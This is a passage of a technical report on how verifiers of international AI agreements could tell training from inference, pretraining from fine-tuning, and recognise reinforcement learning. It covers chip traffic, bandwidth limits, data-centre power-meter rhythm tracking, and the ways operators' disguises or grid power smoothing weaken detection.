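In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. To synchronize, each group has to send and receive a full set of gradients. Inference doesn't require this exchange, because separate copies of a model can answer different users independently.

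*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrices within each layer across chips. The chips have to exchange partial results at every layer, so they need very fast links. Inference with a large model produces the same kind of traffic in its forward pass, so heavy traffic inside a server is weak evidence of training.

With *pipeline parallelism*, each chip or group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. Training also sends gradients backward. Scher and Thiergart suggest networking equipment that would let data flow only forward, though they think it would probably need a custom design. The equipment would still need a narrow return path during inference, since each generated token becomes part of the input for the next.

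Scher and Thiergart compare gradient traffic with token traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Meta did most of the model's pretraining in data-parallel groups of 128 H100s. With 16-bit gradients, each group would have to send and receive about 810 GB per batch. At 6.2 seconds per batch, this is 131 GB per second in each direction.

The estimate for inference is based on a published rate of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs, scaled up to a group of 128. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 128,000 and fits in 17 bits, so the group needs about 85 kilobytes per second. Training the model therefore takes about 1.5 million times as much communication between groups as serving it.

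Some ways of serving a model produce far more traffic than this. An operator who runs prefill on one group of chips and decode on another must send the key-value cache between them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or about 20 GB per second at 40,000 prompt tokens per second. That is only six or seven times less than the gradient traffic. Models that send each token through a few specialized parts, stored on different chips, also produce heavy traffic during inference.

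The pattern of traffic may then reveal more than its volume. Gradients travel in both directions and in the same quantity at every step, while a transferred cache travels one way and its size varies with the requests. A verifier could see this difference even if the operator encrypted the contents. But Baker and colleagues list analyzing traffic between chips as an open challenge, even for a verifier who can read the contents and only has to check that a cluster ran the work the operator claims.

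Training methods designed for slow networks weaken the traffic signal. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains separately for many steps, then combines its changes with the other groups'. In experiments cited by Scher and Thiergart, a language model with 150 million parameters performed about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary data parallelism. At 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500. LoRA also reduces traffic, because the groups exchange gradients only for the added matrices. Training on a single group avoids traffic between groups altogether.

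### Limiting traffic to prevent large training runs

A verifier could cap the traffic between chips to make large training runs impractical, instead of trying to recognize training from its traffic. Scher and Thiergart develop a design in which chips sit in *pods* of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors and cameras check the cables and switches, so no one needs to see any code. The operator gains nothing by making training look like inference, because the slow connections affect it either way.

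Their example limit is 1 megabit, or 125 kilobytes, per second in each direction. They chose it by assuming that an operator would use the best methods for slow networks, exchanging gradients 100 times less often and compressing them by a factor of 100. This would reduce the bandwidth needed to train the Llama model from 131 GB to 13.1 MB per second, which is still about 100 times the limit. At the limit, an exchange that the run needs every ten minutes would take 18 hours.

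Splitting the layers between pods doesn't avoid the limit either. For a hypothetical model spread over 128 pods and designed to pass relatively little data between layers, the calculated speed is 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing that data another hundredfold would raise the speed to 1,250, compared with about 2.6 million in Meta's run.

Distributed training could still improve. Allowing for better methods has already cut the gap between training and inference from 1.5 million to about 150. The experiments behind that allowance date from 2023 and 2024 and used much smaller models, so the true requirement for a frontier run could be higher or lower. Scher and Thiergart think the gap is unlikely to close, partly because text compresses well, probably to less than one bit per token, which would let the verifier tighten the limit without slowing text inference.

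The limit also hinders permitted work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that allows fast transfers perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could try to exchange gradients during these openings, but at Meta's pace a pod would complete about 28,000 steps between them, far more than the 500 between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiments. Images, audio and video are a harder problem because they may need more than the limit allows, and sending key-value caches between pods would too. Operators might have to keep some pods for text only and accept closer monitoring of the others.

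Secret connections are another risk. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment that trained a model with 1 billion parameters over links of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone. To prevent secret wireless connections, they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A government could also leave the agreement and quickly replace the switches. Chips built to communicate quickly only with a fixed set of others would be harder to convert, but Scher and Thiergart expect them to take three to five years to develop. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could let a verifier confirm which chips are working together and limit how many do.

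*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds restrictions on bandwidth or latency in five of them.

But the limit restricts only the size of a training run. At the speed assumed earlier, a single pod would take just over two years to train a 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, but about 11 minutes to fine-tune it on 100 million tokens. The full optimizer data fits easily in the pod's memory, and the training text would pass through the slow connection in less than half an hour. If developers spend most of their computation on generating training data, as Scher and Thiergart think they might, the limit would not slow that work, because generating the data is inference.

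## Telling training from inference at a data centre's power meter

In a large training run, the gradient exchange that loads the network also makes power draw dip, and the dips repeat with each iteration. One meter on the cable into the building could monitor thousands of chips, provided this rhythm distinguishes training from the data centre's other activities.

### Why the swings add up in training

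The chips in a training run work in step, so their swings in power add up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes power readings from racks of H100s during a large production run. It reports that a GPU draws close to its rated maximum while computing and can fall close to idle power while communicating. The swings can reach tens of megawatts within a single data centre.

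Chips that serve different users do not need to run in sync. With *continuous batching*, a server adds and drops requests at every decode step, so its power draw has no steady rhythm, and one server's peaks tend to coincide with another's dips.

If 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kilowatt in step, the site's power swings by 10 megawatts. If they vary independently, the swing is only about 100 kilowatts, because the total fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of servers.

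### A model with two power levels

Few power recordings from large training runs are public, so researchers mostly work with simulated ones. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a model of training power to study whether data centres could set off oscillations in the grid. In its simplest form:

- each run has a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and the timing of individual steps varies around it by about 10 percent;
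- for 55 to 80 percent of each step, the run draws its full power, *P*;
- for the rest of the step, it draws about 0.7 × *P*.

A 100-megawatt run with a 1 Hz cadence might therefore draw 100 megawatts for 0.65 seconds and 70 megawatts for 0.35 seconds of each second. Ko and Zhu's model adds small random variations at both levels, and uses the same pattern with different values for fine-tuning. To represent a whole site, they assign 90 percent of the AI power to one dominant run and divide the rest among smaller ones, a split they describe as an educated estimate.

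The other values come from published measurements, but Ko and Zhu could only compare their simulated traces with real ones qualitatively. Researchers at AWS and Meta told them that the traces matched their experience. The 30 percent drop is small compared with the drop to near-idle power that Choukse and colleagues describe, so real swings may be easier to see than simulated ones.

Ko and Zhu left out inference, which they assumed would run intermittently on separate, low-power equipment. Kimpson and colleagues modelled inference for comparison. In their model, average power is half the training run's peak, and power fluctuates randomly by about 40 percent of that peak, at every frequency from 0.1 to 4 Hz, with short bursts for prefill.

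The inference simulation is deliberately noisy. It represents a single serving system, rather than many independent copies whose fluctuations would offset one another. Over the range of frequencies searched, the simulated power draw varies more for inference than for training, but no single frequency stands out.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a whole training run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. These changes in speed spread the run's signal over many frequencies, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency picks up only part of it.

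Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. Their detector works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and computes how strongly power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a *spectrogram*, a grid of frequency against time.
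2. It divides each value by the median for its frame and takes the logarithm. In this *contrast map*, a frequency 20 times as strong as the median gets about 3 points and the median itself gets 0. A general rise in the site's power doesn't affect the map.
3. It looks for the *best path* through the map, choosing one frequency in each frame. The path collects the points it passes through and loses 1 point for each step up or down the list of frequencies between frames.

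The detection score is the path's total divided by the number of frames:

*score = (points collected − frequency steps moved) / 36*

A training rhythm worth 3 points in every frame would score about 2.5 if its frequency moved one step every second frame. In inference, the strongest frequency changes roughly at random between frames, so a path must either make long jumps, which lower its score, or accept weak values. One simulated inference window scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

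There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons, because it stores only the best path leading to each frequency in each frame.

### Detection rates

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on 200 simulated windows with a dominant training run and 200 with inference in its place. Both sets included small training and fine-tuning runs in the background. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every run whose cadence had a typical drift of up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent of runs at an extreme drift of 1.5 Hz. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with no drift, but only 59 percent with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 percent with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

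The 1 percent is a rough figure because it rests on only two of the 200 inference windows exceeding the threshold. It would also be too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site that ran only inference would set off about three false alarms a day.

For longer observation, Kimpson and colleagues combine the results from multiple windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference windows and compute *p*, roughly the share of simulated windows that score at least as high. Each observed window contributes a factor of 1/(2√*p*), and the verifier multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Without training, the factor averages 1, so the product does not tend to grow. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 simulations contributes a factor of about 35. Two such windows are enough to raise the alarm,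 so the verifier could detect a clear case of training in ten minutes.

This test raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run. But it relies on false alarms in different windows being independent, which would not hold if some equipment cycled all day.

Disguising training weakens the tracker. The strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but over a day the combined test still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. Nearly all of the runs it missed would have gone undetected even with longer monitoring. For a model with 30 million parameters, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same loss, though retuning lowered the smaller figure to 81 percent. The increase may be quite different for a frontier model.

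### What the meter has to do

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second reduced detection about as much, even with 20 readings per second, because it removes any cycle that lasts one second.

The minimum of two readings per second is enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast variations. At that rate, a meter can't properly represent anything faster than 1 Hz, so a 1.3 Hz rhythm appears at 0.7 Hz. The tracker still works, because any rhythm it can follow is enough. But many meters filter out fast variations to prevent this folding, and with a sharp filter the verifier would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range.

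Folding can also create a false rhythm. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas whose power oscillated at about 23 Hz. A grid instrument reporting 30 times a second showed the oscillation at 7.5 Hz and half its true size. An unfiltered meter taking two readings a second would show a 23 Hz oscillation at 1 Hz, in the middle of the range the tracker uses to detect training. A faster meter is therefore worth the small extra cost.

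*Phasor measurement units*, which are already common on the grid, are suitable instruments because they report 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Control-room systems usually update every one to five seconds, which is too slow. Chatterjee and colleagues consider phasor measurement units well proven between 0.1 and 2 Hz, which covers the tracker's whole range. A verifier could perhaps measure at the substation without entering the data centre.

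### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating schedule of high and low power, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model:

- a program that computes gradients but never updates the weights;
- a repetitive program unrelated to AI;
- a power controller that switches up and down;
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts;
- a program that carries out full training steps and discards every update.

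Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score each labelled all five loads as training in at least 97 percent of windows. No improvement in the analysis would fix the last case, because its power trace is the same as that of real training.

An operator trying to hide training wouldn't run that program, but some of the others could get an honest operator falsely accused. Large batches of offline inference and servers dedicated to prefill may also run in regular cycles. On a real A100, an older data-centre GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that the card's power management added a rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Such rhythms should matter less at a large site, where they aren't synchronised across cards. A verifier could compile a list of known rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors, but would need access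 to the hardware.

Many sites would also be allowed to do some training. The tracker would detect a permitted fine-tuning run too, and its score doesn't measure how much computation the run uses. Enforcing a rule that only restricts runs above a certain size would therefore need other evidence.

### Evidence from real data centres

Nobody has yet tried the tracker on power readings from a real training cluster. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, which is a poor substitute because it has no other chips to wait for, so the training rhythm changed its 370-watt draw by only a few watts. They plan a test with several GPUs and an external meter.

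Public recordings of data-centre power use are scarce. In a question-and-answer document from NASPI (2026), a North American group that works on grid measurement, a webinar attendee called data-centre load profiles "very hard to come by". The available measurements confirm that the swings reach the grid. Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce a profile from a working AI data centre that shows both slow and fast cycles. Vanfretti (2026) analysed power swings at a data-centre substation in Dominion Energy's grid. The swings appeared after a line outage and at first looked like grid instability, but longer recordings suggested a load cycling up and down.

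These measurements also suggest that the tracker's frequency range is too narrow. Chatterjee and colleagues put typical iteration cycles at 0.1 to 1 Hz, and Choukse and colleagues describe power drops at intervals ranging from a second or less to tens of seconds. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run took 6.2 seconds per batch, or 0.16 Hz, which is about half the lowest frequency the tracker searches. Sharp drops in power also produce higher-frequency overtones, which the tracker might detect, but this is untested. Searching lower frequencies with longer frames would be more reliable, and the longer frames should be acceptable for a run that lasts weeks.

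The method does not cover *asynchronous* training, in which chips don't all wait for one another. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one such run, and their three classifiers detected it in 47, 59 and 100 percent of windows. Some reinforcement learning is asynchronous, so the limitation affects more than a few unusual systems.

### Smoothing to protect the grid

The greatest threat to this method may come from electrical engineers who smooth out a data centre's power swings to protect the grid, not to hide training. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of them can build up large oscillations or wear out turbine shafts. In 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida with a swing of about 200 megawatts set off oscillations that stopped only when its operator shut it down. Choukse and colleagues warn that large training runs could produce bigger swings.

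Chatterjee and colleagues list limits on power swings that grid companies have begun to propose. The American Transmission Company would restrict repeated swings to 25 megawatts, and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to 10 megawatts within any five seconds. In Ko and Zhu's model, the power draw of a 100-megawatt training run swings by 30 megawatts. To comply with ERCOT's limit, that run would have to cut its swing to a third, and a 1,000-megawatt run to a thirtieth. A fixed limit in megawatts therefore weakens the signal most for the largest runs, which a verifier has most reason to look for.

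Alberta's grid operator has proposed a much stricter limit of 16 kilowatts of change per 100 milliseconds. At 1 Hz, power could then rise by at most 80 kilowatts in the half second before it falls again. The power swings of the 100-megawatt run would shrink by a factor of nearly 400.

Developers have three main ways to comply, according to Choukse and colleagues. First, software can give chips extra work during quiet phases, which slowed the main job by less than 5 percent in their tests but wastes energy. Second, the GPU can enforce a minimum power level itself. NVIDIA offers this on its GB200 chips, along with limits on how fast power may rise or fall. In a simulation based on the H100 readings, setting the minimum at 90 percent of rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Third, batteries or capacitors can charge during communication and discharge during computation, which wastes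 little energy but requires extra equipment.

Stabilizing the power load was one of the problems Microsoft had to address to operate its largest supercomputers, according to a post on a company blog, *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025). Research on further stabilization methods continues in *EasyRider* (2026), *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026).

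The tracker can probably still detect training after moderate smoothing. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that removed half of the swing near the training frequency, detection barely changed. Removing 90 percent or more cut it to between 45 and 63 percent in the worst cases. The GB200's own smoothing still allows a GPU's power to vary by at least 20 percent of its rating, so it may not hide the training rhythm by itself. Enough energy storage could flatten the load completely, so a steady reading at a site that had it would not be evidence that the operator isn't training.

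The verifier could respond by metering the power between the storage and the chips, or by metering the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either is straightforward if the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. But Choukse and colleagues recommend putting it inside each rack, close to the equipment that converts the incoming power. The verifier would then need meters there too, and would lose much of the convenience of measuring a whole site from one cable.

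## Telling pretraining from fine-tuning

A verifier who records a single training step cannot tell pretraining from fine-tuning by the sequence of operations if both run the same program on the same chips and the same batch of text. Pretraining starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from the weights of a finished language model. In both, the chips multiply matrices of the same sizes in the same order, work back through the layers and update every weight.

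### When the steps are the same

The argument assumes that the two runs share an architecture, an optimizer and a batch shape, and that both train all the weights. If one of these assumptions fails, the steps will differ, but usually because of a choice that the operator could have made in either kind of training:

- A different architecture changes the sizes of the matrices. But a fine-tuned model usually keeps the architecture it had in pretraining.
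- A different optimizer changes the length of the update. Adam moves about 28 bytes per parameter, while an optimizer that keeps no running averages would move about 12.
- A different batch shape changes the length of the forward and backward passes. Pretraining usually cuts text into sequences of one fixed length, while the conversations used in fine-tuning vary in length and can make the steps uneven. Many developers pack short conversations together to fill a fixed length, which removes this difference.
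- Training only some of the weights, as LoRA does, shortens both the backward pass and the update.

The same operations can produce different power traces. The energy a chip uses depends partly on the numbers it processes, so random weights could produce a slightly different trace from trained ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few specialized parts, the weights also determine which parts are used, and an untrained model may distribute the work differently. Both effects should fade as pretraining proceeds, because the weights don't stay random for long. A verifier who starts measuring in the second week of a pretraining run would be measuring a partly trained model.

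### How LoRA differs

LoRA has a much shorter update. Its backward pass also takes about as long as its forward pass, instead of twice as long, because it skips most of the derivatives for the weights.

A fast probe might pick up this ratio, but LoRA and full training can produce the same one. If the operator saves memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, LoRA's ratio rises from 1:1 to 2:1, the same as for full training without the repetition. The length of the update is a better guide. A long update suggests that the operator is training most of the weights, in either pretraining or full fine-tuning. A very short one suggests LoRA and makes ordinary pretraining unlikely.

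Gargiulo and Kulp ran both full fine-tuning and LoRA on all their models, so their published recordings could test this. But like Rahman and Tajdari, they gave every kind of training the same label, and neither study reports how well a classifier could separate the kinds. Gargiulo and Kulp's models were also already trained, so none of the recordings shows pretraining. Given the argument about identical steps, their classifier would probably recognize pretraining as training, but they didn't test this.

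*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same argument. It uses fine-tuning to represent training in general because fine-tuning keeps the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. Its dataset contains power readings from 1,788 fine-tuning runs, taken ten times a second on four types of NVIDIA GPU. It has no pretraining runs, so it can't be used to check whether fine-tuning represents pretraining well.

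It does show that other settings affect power, which rose with model size, batch size and sequence length until the chip approached its limit. After that, extra work mostly made the run slower. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a similar effect of batch size on servers with H100s.

Lighter training methods do not always use less energy. QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits, needs less memory than LoRA or full fine-tuning, but in Wang and colleagues' runs it was slower than both and used more energy. A verifier who notices that two runs draw different amounts of power would have to rule out many other explanations before attributing the difference to the training method.

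### A comparison on the same models

In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran both pretraining and LoRA fine-tuning on four open models. They wanted to know which jobs would slow down least if a data centre cut their power during a grid shortage. They set H200 GPU power limits from 200 to 700 watts and measured how much training speed each job lost.

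Their index divides the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost, then averages the results over the power limits. A job that loses 2 percent of its speed when its power falls by 5 percent scores 2.5. They calculated the index for 25 configurations:

| Type of job | Configurations | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, dense model | 10 | 1.17–1.51 |
| LoRA, dense model | 4 | 1.10–1.52 |
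| Pretraining, mixture of experts | 7 | 1.24–1.57 |
| LoRA, mixture of experts | 4 | 1.79–2.67 |

For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the two ranges almost coincide. Colangelo and colleagues couldn't separate them and treated them as one group. This is surprising because LoRA should be the easiest kind of fine-tuning to tell from pretraining. They took only one reading every five seconds, though, so a faster instrument might still find a difference.

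For mixture-of-experts models, the ranges don't overlap. Two more models, held out for validation, followed the same pattern, at 1.67 for pretraining and 2.13 for LoRA. With so few configurations, the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.11), but it seems worth following up.

Even if the difference is real, the starting weights may not be the cause. Every fine-tuning run used LoRA, and the mixture-of-experts pretraining ran on different software, which in some configurations also divided the experts among the chips. Colangelo and colleagues link high scores to heavy memory use, because the power limits slow a chip's arithmetic but barely affect its memory speed. Full fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model might therefore score much like pretraining.

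To measure the index directly, a verifier would need to control the power limits on the operator's chips. The researchers also estimated it from ordinary memory telemetry. The estimate explained about half of the variation in the index when they left out one configuration at a time, but only a quarter when they left out a whole type of job. Among dense models, the memory readings did not correlate with the index.

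None of these studies tests whether a classifier can separate pretraining from full fine-tuning. If both use the same training program, there is little reason to expect a classifier that sees only a few steps to tell them apart.

### The slower cadence in the facility model

Kimpson and colleagues give the two kinds of training different power patterns in their simulated data centre. The fine-tuning pattern repeats 0.3 to 0.7 times a second, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 for pretraining, and its power falls by about 80 percent between bursts of computation, compared with 30 percent for pretraining. If these figures were right, a verifier could label every run whose pattern repeats less than 0.7 times a second as fine-tuning and would mislabel only about a fifth of pretraining runs.

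But the difference is an assumption of the simulation, which Kimpson and colleagues took from Ko and Zhu and used only to generate background activity. Ko and Zhu, in turn, assembled the fine-tuning figures from several places:

- The cadence comes from server measurements that Patel and colleagues published in 2024. Ko and Zhu add that combining many GPUs suppresses faster variations.
- The share of each step spent computing, 70 to 90 percent, relies on *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (2024). Ko and Zhu reason that fine-tuning uses fewer GPUs and therefore spends less time communicating.
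- They chose the 80 percent drop to represent short communication phases with low power, and cite no measurement for it.

These figures describe small fine-tuning jobs. They wouldn't apply to a fine-tuning run on thousands of chips, which would require the same communication as pretraining. Ko and Zhu say users of the model can adjust the values for other workloads and hardware.

They also apply the pattern only to the early part of fine-tuning. They say power later stays high and nearly steady because the learning rate has fallen. This explanation is doubtful because the learning rate scales each weight change, so lowering it doesn't remove any operations from the step. If power does become steadier late in a run, something else is probably responsible.

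Measurements from actual runs don't fit the two bands. Meta's pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B had a cadence of 0.16 Hz, which is below both bands. Gargiulo and Kulp's fine-tuning runs on three of their larger models had cadences of 0.81 to 0.94 Hz, which fall only in the pretraining band. A verifier using the 0.7 Hz rule would misclassify all four runs. The depth of the power swings is no more reliable, since power in the production training run described by Choukse and colleagues fell close to idle, as it does for fine-tuning in the simulation.

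The cadence depends mainly on how much work each chip does per step. Leaving out communication, the time for one step of full training is roughly:

*step time = 6 × parameters × tokens per chip / operations per second per chip*

An operator might pretrain a model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 chips with 10 million tokens per batch, then fine-tune it on 64 chips with 64,000 tokens per batch. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a step takes about 1.05 seconds in both runs, because each chip processes 1,000 tokens per step. The obvious difference at the power meter is the total draw, which at 700 watts per chip is 7 megawatts for pretraining and about 45 kilowatts for fine-tuning.

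### Duration and scale

The amount of computation separates typical pretraining from typical fine-tuning far better than anything inside a step. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰, which is 15,000 times less. With 10,000 chips at the same speed as before, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second:

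- pretraining takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ / 4 × 10¹⁸ = 1,575,000 seconds, or about 18 days;
- fine-tuning takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ / 4 × 10¹⁸ = 105 seconds, or just under 2 minutes.

A fine-tuning job that takes two minutes on 10,000 chips would take about four and a half hours on 64, and no one would normally use 10,000 chips for it. A verifier therefore has to know how long a job ran, how many chips it used, and which chips were working together. Heim and colleagues expected that cloud companies could probably use data they already have to measure a customer's total computation.

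The records also have to cover the whole run, because a five-minute recording from one chip doesn't show whether its job lasts for hours or weeks. Even a chip that trains continuously for 18 days might be running dozens of customers' fine-tuning jobs one after another. The breaks between jobs should be visible, since each new job has a start-up phase and may have a different rhythm. But a single long run also has breaks. Wang and colleagues found that power fell to a low plateau whenever the software paused to save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model from which training can resume.

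A large operation count is better evidence of pretraining than a small one is of fine-tuning. A run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations is far too large for an ordinary fine-tuning job, but pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, the same number as the fine-tuning job above. Memory use might distinguish these two jobs, since ordinary training with Adam needs about 16 GB for the small model and 1,120 GB for the larger model being fine-tuned. However, the verifier would learn only the model's size from memory use, and someone could also fine-tune a small model on a lot of data.

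### Continued pretraining

The gap of 15,000 also exists only because the example leaves out everything in between. In *continued pretraining*, a developer takes a trained model and trains it further on a large body of text, still predicting the next token. The purpose might be to add a language, improve its programming or bring its knowledge up to date. Post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a finished product, can also be large. For the same model and the same 10,000 chips, the intermediate sizes look like this:

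| Further training, in tokens | Operations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 105 seconds |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.9 hours |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 29 hours |
| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 days |
| 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 18 days |

A six-day run could equally be continued pretraining of this model on 5 trillion tokens or pretraining of a new 35-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, because both take 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The argument about identical steps also applies most fully to continued pretraining, because the developer has good reason to reuse the pretraining software, optimizer, batch size and chips.

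The distinction can be a matter of convention. If an operator pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, stops for a month and then trains it on another 5 trillion, the second run is fine-tuning by the definition used here because it starts from a trained model. Without the break, the same steps would have been the last third of pretraining. A rule could avoid the problem by limiting further computation, whatever the developer calls it.

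### Loading a checkpoint

The data loaded at the start of a run can help distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning. A new pretraining run can generate its random weights on the chips, but fine-tuning has to load existing weights, which take up 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Resuming an interrupted run with Adam usually means loading more, because it also needs the optimizer's data. The 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages take up 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB in total.

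A tap on the connection to the operator's storage could measure such a transfer even if the operator encrypted it. A power reading would be less useful. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, both fine-tuning and inference began with two fairly steady power levels, which they attribute to starting the program and preparing the software. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses early growth in memory use, but to detect training in general.

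The size of the transfer isn't conclusive. Inference also begins by loading 140 GB of weights, so the verifier would first have to establish that the chips went on to train. Some programs create the random weights once, save them and load them onto every chip, which would make a new pretraining run look like fine-tuning. A transfer of 840 GB could come from resuming either pretraining or fine-tuning after an interruption. Long runs restart after hardware failures, so a verifier would see many such transfers and would have to trace each one to the run that saved the checkpoint.

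## Recognising reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning normally loads a model's weights once, at the start, and again only after an interruption. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate rollouts need a recent version of the model, so the operator sends them new weights throughout the run. A verifier might be able to recognize reinforcement learning by these repeated transfers. However, most of the run consists of generating text, and a chip that only generates text may look exactly like one that serves customers.

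### The phases of a step

For a language model, each step of reinforcement learning has five phases:

1. **Generate rollouts.** The chips read a batch of prompts (prefill) and write one or more answers to each (decode). Decode depends mostly on memory speed, and the key-value cache grows as the answers get longer.
2. **Score the rollouts.** If a program assigns the rewards, it may run on ordinary processors and leave the GPUs idle. A scoring model runs a forward pass over each finished answer, much like prefill.
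3. **Compute advantages.** A rollout's *advantage* is how much better it scored than expected. This takes almost no arithmetic, but the GPUs usually also run forward passes to find how probable the model considers each token.
4. **Update the weights.** Forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates make rollouts with positive advantages more likely. This phase has all the physical signs of training, including gradient synchronization if several groups of chips take part.
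5. **Send the new weights to the generators.** This causes a burst of data transfer with little arithmetic.

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the expected score is the average reward of the answers sampled for the same prompt. If four answers to a maths problem get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. GRPO usually also divides these values by their standard deviation. PPO, an older method, predicts the expected score with an additional model called a *critic*. Training the critic adds backward passes and updates.

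Generation is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. A chip has to generate the first 9,999 tokens of an answer before it can start on the 10,000th, whereas training processes all 10,000 together. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this as the main reason generation takes up most of the time in methods such as PPO and GRPO.

### Three layouts

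Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured GPU energy use in reinforcement-learning runs at NVIDIA. They compared three ways of assigning the phases to chips, each of which would look different to a verifier:

| Layout | Power | Memory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phases on the same chips | Each chip alternates between generation and training | Alternates between key-value cache and optimizer data | Weights may never leave the group of chips |
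| Separate pools that take turns | One pool waits while the other works | Generators hold weights and cache, trainers hold optimizer data | Rollouts go to the trainers and weights come back, once per step |
| Separate pools that work at the same time (asynchronous) | Generators work almost constantly, trainers may still wait | Same as for pools that take turns | Same transfers, possibly with no shared pause |

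Chips used for both training and generation can run short of memory. Training a model with 70 billion parameters using Adam needs 980 GB for gradients and optimizer data on top of the weights, and generation needs space for the cache. If the chips can't hold all of this, the software has to move data to the host computer and back at every step, which telemetry would record as regular traffic between chip and host.

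In the first two layouts, training can't begin until every rollout in the batch is complete. *RollPacker* (2025) explains that developers accept this wait because it ensures that every rollout comes from the latest version of the model, which makes training more stable. The wait can be long; *SortedRL* (2026) puts a typical generation phase at 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

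A few very long answers cause much of the delay. In the production workloads that *Seer* (2025) describes, they stretched the end of the phase to nearly half of the generation time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a step in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76 percent of the phase. Power draw across the generating chips should therefore start high and fall as they run out of work. In a busy public service, new requests would keep the chips working.

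Asynchronous training removes much of this pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes generators that switch to new weights in the middle of an answer and keep writing. This produced up to four times as much output from the same chips as waiting for every answer to finish. Sharma and colleagues also changed weights mid-answer, but their generators paused and recomputed their caches, which might appear as a short burst of prefill after each delivery of weights. The Olmo 3 generators kept their old caches, so they would show neither the pause nor the burst.

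### Power readings from a real run

The Olmo 3 project also provides some of the best available power figures. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power of its H100s at intervals of less than a second to estimate the project's environmental impact. Average power differed between stages:

| Stage | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 W |
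| Supervised fine-tuning | 560–660 W |
| Direct preference optimization | 272–361 W |
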